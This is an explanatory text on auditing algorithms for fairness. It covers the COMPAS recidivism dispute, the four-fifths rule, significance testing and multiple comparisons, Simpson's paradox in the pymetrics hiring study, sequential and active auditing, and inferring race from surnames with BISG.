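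ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people assessed there in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and treated medium and high scores together as higher risk. After exclusions, the main comparison of errors covered 7,214 defendants, including these two groups:

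| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (reoffended) | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| False positive rate (higher risk among those who did not reoffend) | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| False negative rate (low risk among those who reoffended) | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Positive predictive value (reoffended among those rated higher risk) | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

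ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants, who were almost twice as likely as white defendants to get a higher-risk rating and then not reoffend. In a statistical model that adjusted for criminal history, later reoffending, age and gender, Black defendants were still 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score. Some critics thought the reporters had set the cutoff too low, but counting only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk made the relative gap larger, with false positive rates of 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants.

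Northpointe replied that the tool was unbiased because a higher-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups, at 63% and 59%. It said that errors naturally differ when one unbiased rule is applied to groups with different distributions of scores. It also said the error rates were of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency", because an official deciding on release knows the score but not whether the defendant will reoffend. Anthony Flores and two colleagues defended the tool on a different ground, that its scores were calibrated.

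In its reply to Northpointe, ProPublica accepted that differing arrest rates would put more Black defendants in the higher-risk category, but called this "not the whole story". The software had rated 59% of Black defendants higher risk, although 51% reoffended, and 35% of white defendants, although 39% reoffended. The statistician Andrew Gelman told the reporters that the system might be unbiased from the point of view of the person passing sentence but biased from the defendant's.

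The same article shows how easy it is to confuse the two viewpoints. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk, but the article presents these figures as the shares of higher-risk defendants who were misclassified. Those shares were actually 37% for Black defendants and 41% for white defendants, which reverses the order.

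Each side was right about the quantity it measured. Under the formula, with base rates of 51% and 39%, a tool this fallible cannot have both equal positive predictive values and equal error rates. Vadlamani and colleagues report that an auditing tool called AVOIR confirmed both sides' claims, each under its own definition of fairness. The disparity can still cause harm. Chouldechova considered a policy that gives high-risk defendants a longer penalty and everyone else a shorter one. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference between the two groups' average penalties equals the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the longer and shorter penalties. If a high-risk rating meant an extra year in custody, Black defendants who would not reoffend would spend about two and a half months longer in custody, on average, than white defendants who would not reoffend.

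Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake in ProPublica's data. ProPublica had removed people with less than two years of follow-up only if they had not reoffended, which wrongly left 998 reoffenders in the data. Northpointe used the same data in its reply without noticing the error. Removing the 998 people lowers the base rates to 43% for Black defendants and 30% for white defendants, and the positive predictive values to 55% and 49%. The false positive rates don't change, because they are calculated only from people who did not reoffend, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. Northpointe's defence becomes slightly weaker, because the gap in positive predictive value grows from about four points to six.

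### Can auditors avoid the conflict?

The theorems concern exact or nearly exact equality, and one argument for taking them less seriously is that an auditor may accept a modest gap. Chouldechova calculated that if COMPAS kept the same positive predictive value for both groups, lowering Black defendants' false positive rate to the white level would require their false negative rate to rise from 28% to around 70%. Letting the positive predictive values differ by even a few points allows many more combinations of error rates. Under the formula, giving Black defendants the same error rates as white defendants would produce a positive predictive value of about 70%, compared with 59% for white defendants. Some people would accept that 11-point gap in exchange for equal error rates. However, the simplest way to equalize them is to set a separate cutoff for each race, which could itself be disparate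 treatment.

Better prediction also narrows the gap between the groups' false positive rates. Suppose a screener has a true positive rate and a positive predictive value of 95% in both groups. With base rates of 50% and 30%, the false positive rates would be 5% and 2.1%, compared with 20% and 8.6% when both measures were 80%. The theorem still applies, but it affects far fewer people. COMPAS was right about only 65% of defendants, so it was much less accurate than this screener.

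Other researchers would drop one of the competing criteria. Barenstein notes that Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel have questioned the value of comparing error rates, because these rates depend on how risk is spread within a group as well as on how the system treats people. For example, a court might know every defendant's true risk, either 20% or 60%, and detain everyone at 60%. One group has 100 people at each level, and another has 150 at 20% and 50 at 60%. The court applies the same rule to everyone, but its false positive rate is 33% for the first group and 14% for the second. An auditor who looked only at those rates might suspect a double standard. The objection is a good reason not to treat unequal error rates as proof of biased treatment, but it does less to address the harm to people detained unnecessarily, who are still more common in the first group.

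An auditor can also compare people who are similar in other respects, which may bring the base rates closer together. Chouldechova tried this with COMPAS. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Adjusting for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge reduced the ratio to 1.72. The adjusted figure is fairer only if the adjustments are legitimate. If police arrest one group more readily, adjusting for previous offences will hide some of the bias.

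Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues for examining how a system reaches its decisions as well as what it decides. A model might favour a group on one variable and penalise it on another, so that selection rates come out equal. To detect this, his method calculates how much each variable contributed to each decision, then trains a second model to predict people's group from those contributions alone. If the predictions are better than chance, the system is treating the groups differently. This test is stricter than demographic parity, but the impossibility theorems still apply. The contributions add up to the system's score, so if they have the same distribution in both groups, the scores do too. Selection rates are then equal at every cutoff, and no useful system can also satisfy equalized odds when base rates differ.

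### The four-fifths rule

US auditors often judge the impact ratio against a threshold of four-fifths. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, trace the threshold to the 1970s, when federal agencies wanted employers to validate any test that had an adverse impact, but validation was technical and expensive. The Uniform Guidelines of 1978 gave the agencies a quick way to decide which employers to look at. The agencies called the ratio a "rule of thumb" and said it was not for resolving individual complaints.

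Under the guidelines, a smaller difference could still count as adverse impact if it was statistically and practically significant, and a larger one might not if the numbers were small. Recruitment also mattered, because an employer that encourages many more people from a disadvantaged group to apply may lower that group's selection rate, and so its impact ratio, while hiring more of its members.

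Courts have generally declined to treat the four-fifths threshold as the legal test. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the Supreme Court noted that the four-fifths rule had not provided "more than a rule of thumb for the courts". A ratio below four-fifths can be enough for the first step of a disparate impact case, but isn't always, and a ratio above it doesn't clear the employer. Courts rely more on tests of whether chance could explain the difference in selection rates.

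The ratio can also give odd results. Raghavan and Kim compare an employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The ratios are 0.75 and 0.81, so only the first employer falls below the threshold, although its hiring rates differ by 0.5 percentage points and the second employer's differ by 17. The result can also depend on whether the auditor counts selections or rejections. The CV screener's ratio is 0.76 for selections, but it rejects 50% of group A and 62% of group B, which gives a ratio of 0.81 for rejections.

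Software has spread the threshold well beyond its original use. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, object that computer scientists turned one part of disparate impact law into a formula and called the formula "disparate impact". They describe the ratio as neither necessary nor sufficient for a legal finding of disparate impact. Such a finding takes all three steps of a disparate impact case, and even the first step requires a suitable comparison population.

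The formula is based on guidelines that compare each group with the one that has the highest selection rate, but a common version, published in 2015, compares a minority with the majority. If an employer selects 40% of the majority, 60% of one minority and 36% of another, the last group's ratio is 0.9 against the majority but 0.6 against the group with the highest rate.

Watkins and colleagues examined seven fairness toolkits, software packages that calculate such metrics. Six included a suggested threshold of 80%. Some of these were intended for finance, where the researchers found no evidence that the law had adopted that threshold. One toolkit, Aequitas, also applied it to metrics that are not in the guidelines, such as the false positive rate. Microsoft's Fairlearn included no threshold, but at least one user who looked for one took the 80% figure from another toolkit.

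Developers can also tune a model to meet a fixed threshold. Raghavan and Kim report that firms often test a model's selection rates, remove the variables that contribute to a disparity, rebuild the model and repeat until it passes. Firms may be sincerely trying to reduce discrimination, but they can also use this process to keep a claim from getting past the first step. A company can choose a cutoff at which the selection rates match, even though one group ranks lower overall. If recruiters then interview people in order of rank, an auditor can learn little from the passing ratio about who gets the job.

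The EEOC's plan to rescind its part of the guidelines would not necessarily end the use of the threshold. According to the agency's summary, quoted in the National Law Review, other agencies' interpretation and application of the guidelines would not change. The plan also does not change the calculation in toolkits or in New York City's law, which requires employers to publish impact ratios but sets no passing mark.

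### How auditors choose a metric

Since no metric is right for every system, auditors usually start with the harm they have identified. If a positive decision leads to detention, the false positive rate matters most, because it measures how often innocent people are detained. If a positive decision brings help, the false negative rate may matter more. US federal probation officers use a risk score called the PCRA to direct support to people likely to reoffend, so someone wrongly rated low risk may not get that support. People also disagree about how much worse one error is than the other. Chouldechova cites estimates for criminal justice in which wrongly rating someone low risk is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as wrongly rating someone high risk.

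The available data limits which fairness metrics an auditor can use, even when it includes labels. Equal opportunity, predictive parity and calibration all treat the label as the truth, so all three are compromised if the labels reflect past discrimination. Demographic parity avoids this problem because it does not use the label, but this also means an auditor cannot use it to tell a good screener from random selection.

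The available evidence also depends on when the audit takes place. In court, it typically consists of who applied and whom the employer selected. A developer testing a model before release also has the outcomes in the training data, and Raghavan and Kim argue that auditors at this stage should use them to look beyond selection rates. If the system produces scores or rankings, the auditor should also check several cutoffs, or the ranking itself, depending on how people will use the output.

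The harm named for the CV screener is the loss of a deserved interview, which suggests equal opportunity as the main standard, and the screener meets it. An auditor in the United States would still report the impact ratio of 0.76, because a plaintiff or regulator is likely to calculate it, and would then ask whether the screener measures what the job requires. The auditor should also report the positive predictive values and warn managers that group B's lower value comes from its lower base rate and is not a reason to mark down an individual applicant.

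## Sample size, small groups and pooled results

The CV screener's impact ratio of 0.76 comes from 800 applicants. The same software would have produced a somewhat different ratio for a different 800. Before treating the figure as a property of the screener, an auditor has to ask whether it could have come from chance differences in who applied.

### Testing for chance

The usual test starts by supposing that the screener selects both groups at the same rate in the long run, then works out how often a gap this large would turn up anyway. With s for a group's selection rate, n for its number of applicants and p̂ for the share selected in both groups together, the calculation is:

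z = (s_A − s_B) ÷ √[p̂(1 − p̂)(1/n_A + 1/n_B)]

The denominator is the standard error, the typical size of a gap that chance alone produces. Here p̂ is 376 out of 800, or 47%, which makes the standard error 4.1 percentage points. The observed gap is 12 points, so z is about 2.9. If the long-run rates were equal, z would fall beyond 1.96 in either direction in 5% of samples, which is the usual cutoff for calling a result statistically significant. It would fall as far out as 2.9 in only about 0.3% of samples. This 0.3% is the p-value, which is not the probability that the screener is fair.

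A confidence interval is more informative because it gives a range of plausible values. The 95% version comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of samples. For a ratio, auditors usually calculate it on a logarithmic scale:

Standard error of ln(ratio) = √[(1 − s_A)/(n_A s_A) + (1 − s_B)/(n_B s_B)]

This comes to 0.099 for the screener. Dividing and multiplying 0.76 by e^(1.96 × 0.099), or 1.21, gives an interval of 0.63 to 0.92. The interval excludes 1, so the auditor can rule out parity, but it includes 0.8, so the auditor can't tell whether the long-run ratio is below four-fifths. Settling that question would take roughly 11,500 applicants if the rates stayed the same.

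If only a quarter as many people had applied, and the screener had selected 75 of 150 from group A and 19 of 50 from group B, the impact ratio would still be 0.76. But z would fall to 1.5 and the interval would widen to between 0.52 and 1.12, making even parity plausible. The smaller audit would also probably miss a real disparity. If the long-run rates really are 50% and 38%, the chance of reaching significance, called the test's power, is about 84% with 800 applicants and about 31% with 200.

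Raghavan and Kim illustrate the problem with two firms that each hire 30% of men and 20% of women. One firm has 100 applicants of each sex and the other has ten of each. The smaller firm hired three men and two women, so hiring one more woman and one fewer man would reverse the disparity and put men below the four-fifths threshold. Raghavan and Kim correctly call the larger firm's disparity more meaningful, but its z-score is only 1.6, below the usual cutoff for statistical significance.

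### Statistical and practical significance

In very large samples, even a small gap can be statistically significant. If a vendor's software selects 50% of one group and 49% of another, with 20,000 people in each, z is 2.0 and the gap is statistically significant, although the impact ratio is 0.98. US courts disagree about whether plaintiffs must also show practical significance, meaning that the gap is large enough to matter.

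In the best-known case, the Boston Police Department tested officers' hair for drugs. Califano and Kappelman (2012), writing on a law firm's blog, report that over eight years Black officers passed at rates of 97% to 99% and white officers at rates of 99% to 100%. The impact ratio was therefore at least 0.97 every year. The plaintiffs' expert still found differences in failure rates of between two and four standard deviations, more than chance would usually produce.

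In 2014 the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this was enough to establish a disparate impact. The officers did not also have to show practical significance (Maatman and Riley, 2014). The court thought the four-fifths rule was the wrong tool for the case. It gave the example, reported by Courthouse News, of a department with 500 Black officers and 1,200 white ones. The department could dismiss 90 Black officers and no white ones without breaching the rule, because 82% of the Black officers would remain. In that example, z would be about 15. The ruling settled only the first of the three steps in a disparate impact case, and the court sent the case back for the other two.

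*Disparate Statistics* (Tobia, 2017) repeats a count of the appeals courts in which the First, Third and Tenth Circuits oppose a practical significance requirement, six others endorse one and three have no clear precedent. Maatman and Riley, however, place the Tenth Circuit among the courts that endorse the requirement. The Fifth Circuit had dismissed a 4.5% difference in selection rates as trivial, whereas the First accepted one of about 1%. Tobia warns that the split may be narrower than it looks, because courts use "practical significance" to ask both whether the disparity is large enough to matter and whether the evidence for it is good. He argues that the size of the disparity should count only when the employer defends the practice as necessary for the job.

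An auditor doesn't have to resolve this, but should write a report that either kind of court can use. For the CV screener, the report should give the p-value, the interval and the number of people affected. The screener shortlisted 76 people from group B, and would have shortlisted 100 at group A's selection rate.

### Small and intersectional groups

Sample size depends on the metric as well as on the number of applicants. The screener's true positive rate for group B is based on only 60 qualified people, so the 95% interval around its 80% runs from about 70% to 90%. Estimates quickly become less precise as the group is divided further. If 80 of group B's 200 applicants are women, and eight of those women are over 50, each decision about one of the eight moves that subgroup's selection rate by 12.5 percentage points.

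Leaving small groups out of the report would hide the people most likely to be overlooked. *KAISEN* (2026), a procedure for auditing models that predict patients' risk of disease, flags groups below a minimum size instead of testing them. It also requires an estimate of how large a disparity would have to be for the test to detect it. A finding of no significant difference means little without that estimate.

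Checking each attribute separately does not solve the problem, as the following invented results show.

| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 70 of 100 selected | 30 of 100 selected | 50% |
| Group B | 30 of 100 selected | 70 of 100 selected | 50% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Software can select women in group A and men in group B at less than half the rate of everyone else and still show parity in separate audits by group and by sex. Michael Kearns and three co-authors named this problem "fairness gerrymandering" in 2018. They proposed checking a large, defined collection of subgroups and multiplying each subgroup's disparity by its share of the population. The weighting makes the standard testable with a realistic amount of data, but it allows large disparities in very small groups. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations, and Kearns and his co-authors proved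 that finding the worst-treated subgroup in a rich collection can be computationally intractable in the worst case.

### False alarms from many tests

Testing more groups also produces more false alarms. If a system treats 20 groups the same as everyone else and an auditor runs an independent test on each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. An auditor who reports only the significant result could accuse a fair system of bias.

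The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the cutoff by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a p-value must be below 0.0025 to count as significant, so the CV screener's p-value of about 0.003 would not qualify. It would if the auditor had planned only that one comparison, which is a good reason to choose the groups before looking at the results.

Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false alarm, so it misses many real disparities. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the disparities an auditor reports. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/20, the second with 0.05 × 2/20 and so on. The auditor then finds the last p-value that falls below its cutoff and counts it and all those ranked before it as significant. Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.003, 0.006,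 0.009 and 0.04, and the other 15 are above 0.05. Bonferroni keeps only the first, while Benjamini–Hochberg keeps the first four.

### How pooling hides or creates a disparity

Combining data from several jobs or employers gives an auditor a larger sample, but it can change the audit's result. The table shows two invented vendors, each screening applicants for a warehouse job and a finance job.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
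|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor 1, warehouse | 240 of 300 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 1.00 |
| Vendor 1, finance | 20 of 100 (20%) | 60 of 300 (20%) | 1.00 |
| Vendor 1, pooled | 260 of 400 (65%) | 140 of 400 (35%) | 0.54 |
| Vendor 2, warehouse | 80 of 100 (80%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Vendor 2, finance | 120 of 300 (40%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 0.50 |
| Vendor 2, pooled | 200 of 400 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 1.00 |

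Vendor 1 treats the groups identically in each job, but most of group B applied for the job that was harder to get, so pooling the results creates a large disparity. Vendor 2 disadvantages group B in both jobs, but most of group B applied for the easier one, which raises its overall rate to group A's and hides the disparity. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every category can vanish or reverse in the total.

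The separate figures are usually the right ones for judging a screening tool, because each applicant competes for a particular job. The pooled figure for Vendor 1 may still deserve attention, since if the employer steered group B towards the finance job, the steering itself could be the discriminatory practice.

### The Stanford hiring study

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied pooling using records of real decisions from pymetrics, a company whose software screens job applicants by how they play online games. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommended those above 0.5. The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between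 December 2018 and December 2022.

The researchers counted a position as having adverse impact if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and z was at least 1.96. They tested only positions with at least 30 applicants who had reported their race, and then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

| Group | Selection rate, all positions pooled | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction |
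|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

In the pooled data, the lowest impact ratio among these groups is 0.90, for Black applicants, which is well above the 0.80 threshold of the four-fifths test. An earlier analysis by pymetrics had also pooled the data and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny. Among the positions tested individually, about one in ten had adverse impact against Black applicants. Those positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants, and the positions with adverse impact against Asian applicants received 15% of all applications from Asian applicants. If the software had recommended Black and Asian applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, about 11,500 more applications from Black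 applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, gives the 26% and 15% as shares of applicants, but they are shares of applications. The shares of people who applied to at least one such position are higher, at 31% and 19%. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Dunham that the pattern was roughly like a model favouring a group for warehouse jobs and disfavouring it for finance jobs, so that the average looks balanced. This is simpler than Simpson's paradox, because the disparities point in opposite directions and cancel out.

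The result is surprising because pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model. Outside researchers funded by the company had inspected seven models and confirmed that training constrained them to avoid adverse impact. Real applicants may have differed from the people whose data pymetrics used to check its models, but the study did not test this explanation.

The true number of affected positions could be higher or lower than reported. Only 40% of applicants had reported their race, and fewer than half of the positions had enough data to test for Black applicants, so Bommasani and colleagues expect that they missed some adverse impact. They may also have counted some positions whose true ratio is above 0.8, because their criterion requires only that the observed ratio be below 0.8 and that chance be unlikely to explain the gap from parity. The CV screener meets both conditions, although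 its true ratio could be 0.9. In small positions, only large observed gaps reach significance, so the significant gaps are probably overstated on average. The researchers could not measure whether the models picked good workers or how recruiters used the recommendations, and one vendor's games may not represent other hiring software.

The same records showed a harm that group comparisons cannot detect. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any of them, a higher share than if the decisions had been independent. This is partly because pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days. The researchers compared the pattern with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms, where rejections across employers were about as frequent as independent decisions would predict. They also ran 939 applicants through 495 models,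 and at least 52 models would have recommended each applicant. People could avoid total rejection by applying more widely, but they would need about 25 applications to reduce the risk below 0.1%, compared with ten if decisions were independent.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors measure adverse impact for each position, whereas official guidance for New York City's audit law appears to pool the data across positions. Measuring each position separately makes the estimates less precise, since the pymetrics data contain only about 90 applications from Black applicants per position on average. An auditor can report both pooled and per-position figures, and treat an unremarkable pooled ratio as a reason to look at the individual positions.

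### Testing as the data arrives

A deployed system keeps making decisions, so an auditor may want to check it repeatedly and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Ordinary significance tests are not valid when used this way. An auditor who checks a fair system ten times at regular intervals, and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, will raise a false alarm about 19% of the time.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, avoid the problem by imagining a gambler who doubts that the system is fair. She starts with $1 and sees the decisions in pairs, one from each group. Before each pair, she chooses a stake λ, and her wealth W then changes as follows, where Ŷ is again the decision (1 or 0):

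W_new = W_old × [1 + λ(Ŷ_A − Ŷ_B)]

With a stake of 0.24, her wealth grows by 24% when the screener selects the applicant from group A and rejects the one from group B. It shrinks by 24% in the reverse case and stays the same if both get the same decision. If the selection rates are equal, no betting strategy can make her wealth grow on average, and by Ville's inequality, the chance that it *ever* reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check after every pair and declare a disparity when her wealth reaches $20, with a false alarm rate of at most 5% over the whole audit.

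For the CV screener, the best constant stake is 0.24, and a gambler using it would need roughly 200 pairs to reach $20, which would use up all of group B's applicants. In practice the gambler has to learn the best stake from earlier pairs, which takes longer. Chugg and colleagues proved that the expected number of pairs is at most proportional to (1/Δ²) × log(1/(Δ²α)), where Δ is the gap between the groups and α is the permitted false alarm rate. Halving the gap therefore multiplies this upper limit by at least four.

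The guarantee assumes that the auditor samples people at random within each group, or knows the sampling probabilities well enough to correct for them. It still holds if the software or the population changes, provided the groups' rates stay equal. The test is certain to detect a disparity that appears later only if the disparity persists. An auditor can also permit a small gap, but the test then takes longer the closer the true gap is to the permitted one. The method has no stopping rule for declaring a system fair, so a gambler's failure to make money does not show that the system is fair.

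Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, propose a test that can conclude either that a gap is within the permitted limit or that it exceeds it. After each decision, the test compares how well the data fit the two possibilities, and it stops when one fits sufficiently better. Audits of systems close to the limit often ran out of data before reaching a verdict. Audits of equal opportunity also needed more data than audits of selection rates, because they could use only the people who truly had the property being predicted. Pitsiorlas and colleagues do not claim an exact error guarantee for their stopping points, which makes their test more flexible than the betting method but less secure.

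### Choosing which inputs to test

An auditor who can submit inputs to a system can also save effort by choosing them well, which is called active auditing. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) train two substitute models that both match the answers received so far, one with the largest possible disparity and the other with the smallest. The auditor then submits the inputs on which the two models differ most, which narrows the range between the two disparities.

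They measured how well a system ranks positive cases above negative ones in each group, and aimed to estimate the difference between groups to within 0.02. For a hate speech detector that they had deliberately biased, the method needed 144 queries on average, compared with 5,956 for random sampling balanced across groups. For GPT-4.1-mini, identifying people's occupations from biographies, it needed 340 instead of 1,748. The advantage was much smaller when an error of 0.05 was acceptable. The auditor must already have the correct labels and everyone's group membership, and the range is reliable only if the substitutes imitate the real system closely enough.

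*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) presents a way to find the largest gap in selection rates between any two of many groups. Sampling each group separately requires a number of queries proportional to k/ε², where k is the number of groups and ε the acceptable error. The paper's auditor instead submits sets of people, one from each group. The company replies only with comparisons, such as whether the system favoured the first person over the second, which reveals less about its model. The auditor keeps a list of every pattern of comparisons that fits the replies so far, and skips any set of people on which the remaining patterns agree.

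They proved that, with high probability, the auditor's final pattern is wrong for at most a chosen share of such sets. The number of queries needed depends on how complicated the possible patterns are, and for some kinds of model, choosing the queries does not reduce that number. The proof assumes that the true pattern is on the auditor's initial list and that the company replies honestly. A second version tolerates some false replies by submitting many similar sets and taking the most common answer, which works only if most answers are correct. In tests on three standard datasets with two to four groups, the method was generally more accurate than simple sampling after 1,000 queries. In one test on the COMPAS data, its average error rose only from 0.019 to 0.021 with a 40% chance of manipulation.

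## Missing demographic data, proxies and faulty labels

The Stanford researchers knew the race of only 40% of pymetrics' applicants, and many auditors know less. US law forbids lenders to discriminate by race, but generally bars them from asking about race on applications for credit other than mortgages. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) notes that lenders may invite applicants to volunteer this information for compliance checks. It also notes that health plans can ask new members about race but cannot get this information for existing members.

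### Three ways to find out someone's group

Asking people their race and gender is usually the best method, since both depend largely on how people identify themselves. However, some people will not answer, and they may differ from those who do. If the applicants who skip the question are mostly those who expect to be treated badly, the audit will miss many of the people it most needs to cover. Records that look complete can also be wrong. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* warns that health records may contain missing or incorrect information about patients' race.

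An auditor can also link the company's records to a file that already contains the attribute, such as a voter register. Matching by name and address tends to miss more people from minority groups, and the company may have no right to see the linked records. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) describes a British proposal for trusted intermediaries to hold the demographic data and allow comparisons without disclosing anyone's race to the company.

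The third option is to infer people's group from other information. This is the cheapest method and the least accurate.

### Inferring race from a surname and an address

The standard method in the United States is Bayesian improved surname geocoding (BISG). It combines two sets of census figures:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

The first term on the right is the share of people with that surname who belong to each race. The second is the share of each race's whole population that lives in the place. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the auditor multiplies the two terms for each race, then divides each product by the sum of the products so that the probabilities add up to 100%.

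Suppose an applicant has a surname whose holders are 60% White, 30% Black and 10% Hispanic. Her neighbourhood is home to one in every 100,000 White Americans, six in every 100,000 Black Americans and two in every 100,000 Hispanic Americans.

| | P(race \| surname) | P(place \| race), per 100,000 | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.60 | 1 | 0.6 | 23% |
| Black | 0.30 | 6 | 1.8 | 69% |
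| Hispanic | 0.10 | 2 | 0.2 | 8% |

Her surname alone suggested that she was White, but her address makes it more likely that she is Black.

The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surname and place are unrelated. This assumption fails when relatives live near one another. The census list also omits surnames with fewer than 100 holders, and *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) reports that this excludes many minority surnames. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) reports that about 90% of voters have a surname on the list. Standard BISG gives the rest a generic starting probability. A variant called BIFSG adds first names.

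### How often the method is wrong

*Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (Dasanaike, 2026) tested BIFSG on voter files from six southern states that record self-reported race. The table shows how often the race BIFSG rated most probable matched the race voters reported.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 55.2% | 64.8% |
| Hispanic | 79.0% | 85.8% |
| Black | 77.8% | 76.0% |
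| White | 90.6% | 91.9% |

Marriage explains much of the difference between Asian women and men. When a woman takes the surname of a husband of another race, the formula tends to classify her as his race. When Dasanaike left out women who shared a surname with a partner of another race, the gap between Asian women and men fell from 9.6 to 4.9 percentage points. North Carolina's files also record earlier surnames. Among Hispanic women there who had changed their surname and shared the new surname with a man of another race they lived with, BIFSG classified 10.9% correctly using the current surname and 50.6% using the earlier one.

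Xin and colleagues report 73.9% accuracy for Black voters in North Carolina, but this is the positive predictive value, the share of people labelled Black who are Black. Accuracy can also mean the share of Black voters who are labelled Black, which was only 65% of the 433,825 in their data. BIFSG labelled another 32% as White.

Other name-based tools have similar problems. *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* compared eight of them with the answers of 19,924 scholars. The tools got the gender of Chinese women wrong 43% of the time, and the race of Black people from highly educated families wrong 80% of the time, according to the research team's summary, *What's in a Name?*

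### How wrong guesses change the measured gap

These errors can make a disparity look larger than it is, so an auditor cannot treat the measured gap as a minimum. Chen and colleagues give an example in which a rich neighbourhood has 70 applicants from group A and 30 from group B, and a poor one has 30 from A and 70 from B. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and no one in the poor one. The true approval rates are 70% for A and 30% for B, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who knows only addresses, and assigns everyone to the larger group in their neighbourhood, will calculate rates of 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points.

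The auditor could instead count each person in the rich neighbourhood as 0.7 of a member of A and 0.3 of a member of B, and do the reverse in the poor one. This weighting gives the correct gap of 40 points, but only because the lender treated neighbours alike. If it had favoured members of A over their neighbours from B, weighting would have missed that part of the disparity. Chen and colleagues checked both methods against self-reported race in about 17 million real mortgage applications, and found that assigning people to a group overstated disparities, while weighting understated them. The result of assignment also depends on how high a probability the auditor requires before assigning someone to a group. Raising it from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants left out from 6.5% to 63%.

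Xin and colleagues found a similar exaggeration in car insurance. They gave each North Carolina voter the average monthly premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code. By self-reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 higher than White voters'. With race inferred by BIFSG, the gap was $3.42. If BIFSG's errors had been unrelated to premiums within each race, they would have mixed the groups and shrunk the gap to $1.71. But premiums vary by ZIP code, and so do the errors, because BIFSG tends to assign people to the most common group where they live.

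*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) presents a correction called BIRDiE, which draws on differences between surnames. A simplified example shows the principle. Suppose two surnames are equally common in one neighbourhood. Holders of the first are 80% Black and 20% White, and a lender approves 44% of them. Holders of the second are 20% Black and 80% White, and it approves 56%. If b and w are the approval rates for Black and White applicants, then:

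0.8b + 0.2w = 0.44 and 0.2b + 0.8w = 0.56

The solution is b = 40% and w = 60%, a gap of 20 points. Weighting would have given a gap of only 7 points.

The equations work only if surnames are unrelated to the outcome after accounting for race and the other facts the auditor has recorded. Married surnames can break this condition, because women who marry someone of another race may differ in other ways from women who don't. In Dasanaike's data, BIRDiE nearly doubled the apparent gender gap in party preference among Asian voters.

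Regulators have relied on BISG despite these problems. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used it in a 2013 case against Ally Bank, which Chen and colleagues say led to a $98 million fine over car loans. Republican staff in Congress called the method "junk science". Meta adopted a BISG-based method to reduce racial bias in how it delivers advertisements as part of a settlement with the US government, according to *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (Greengard and Gelman, 2023).

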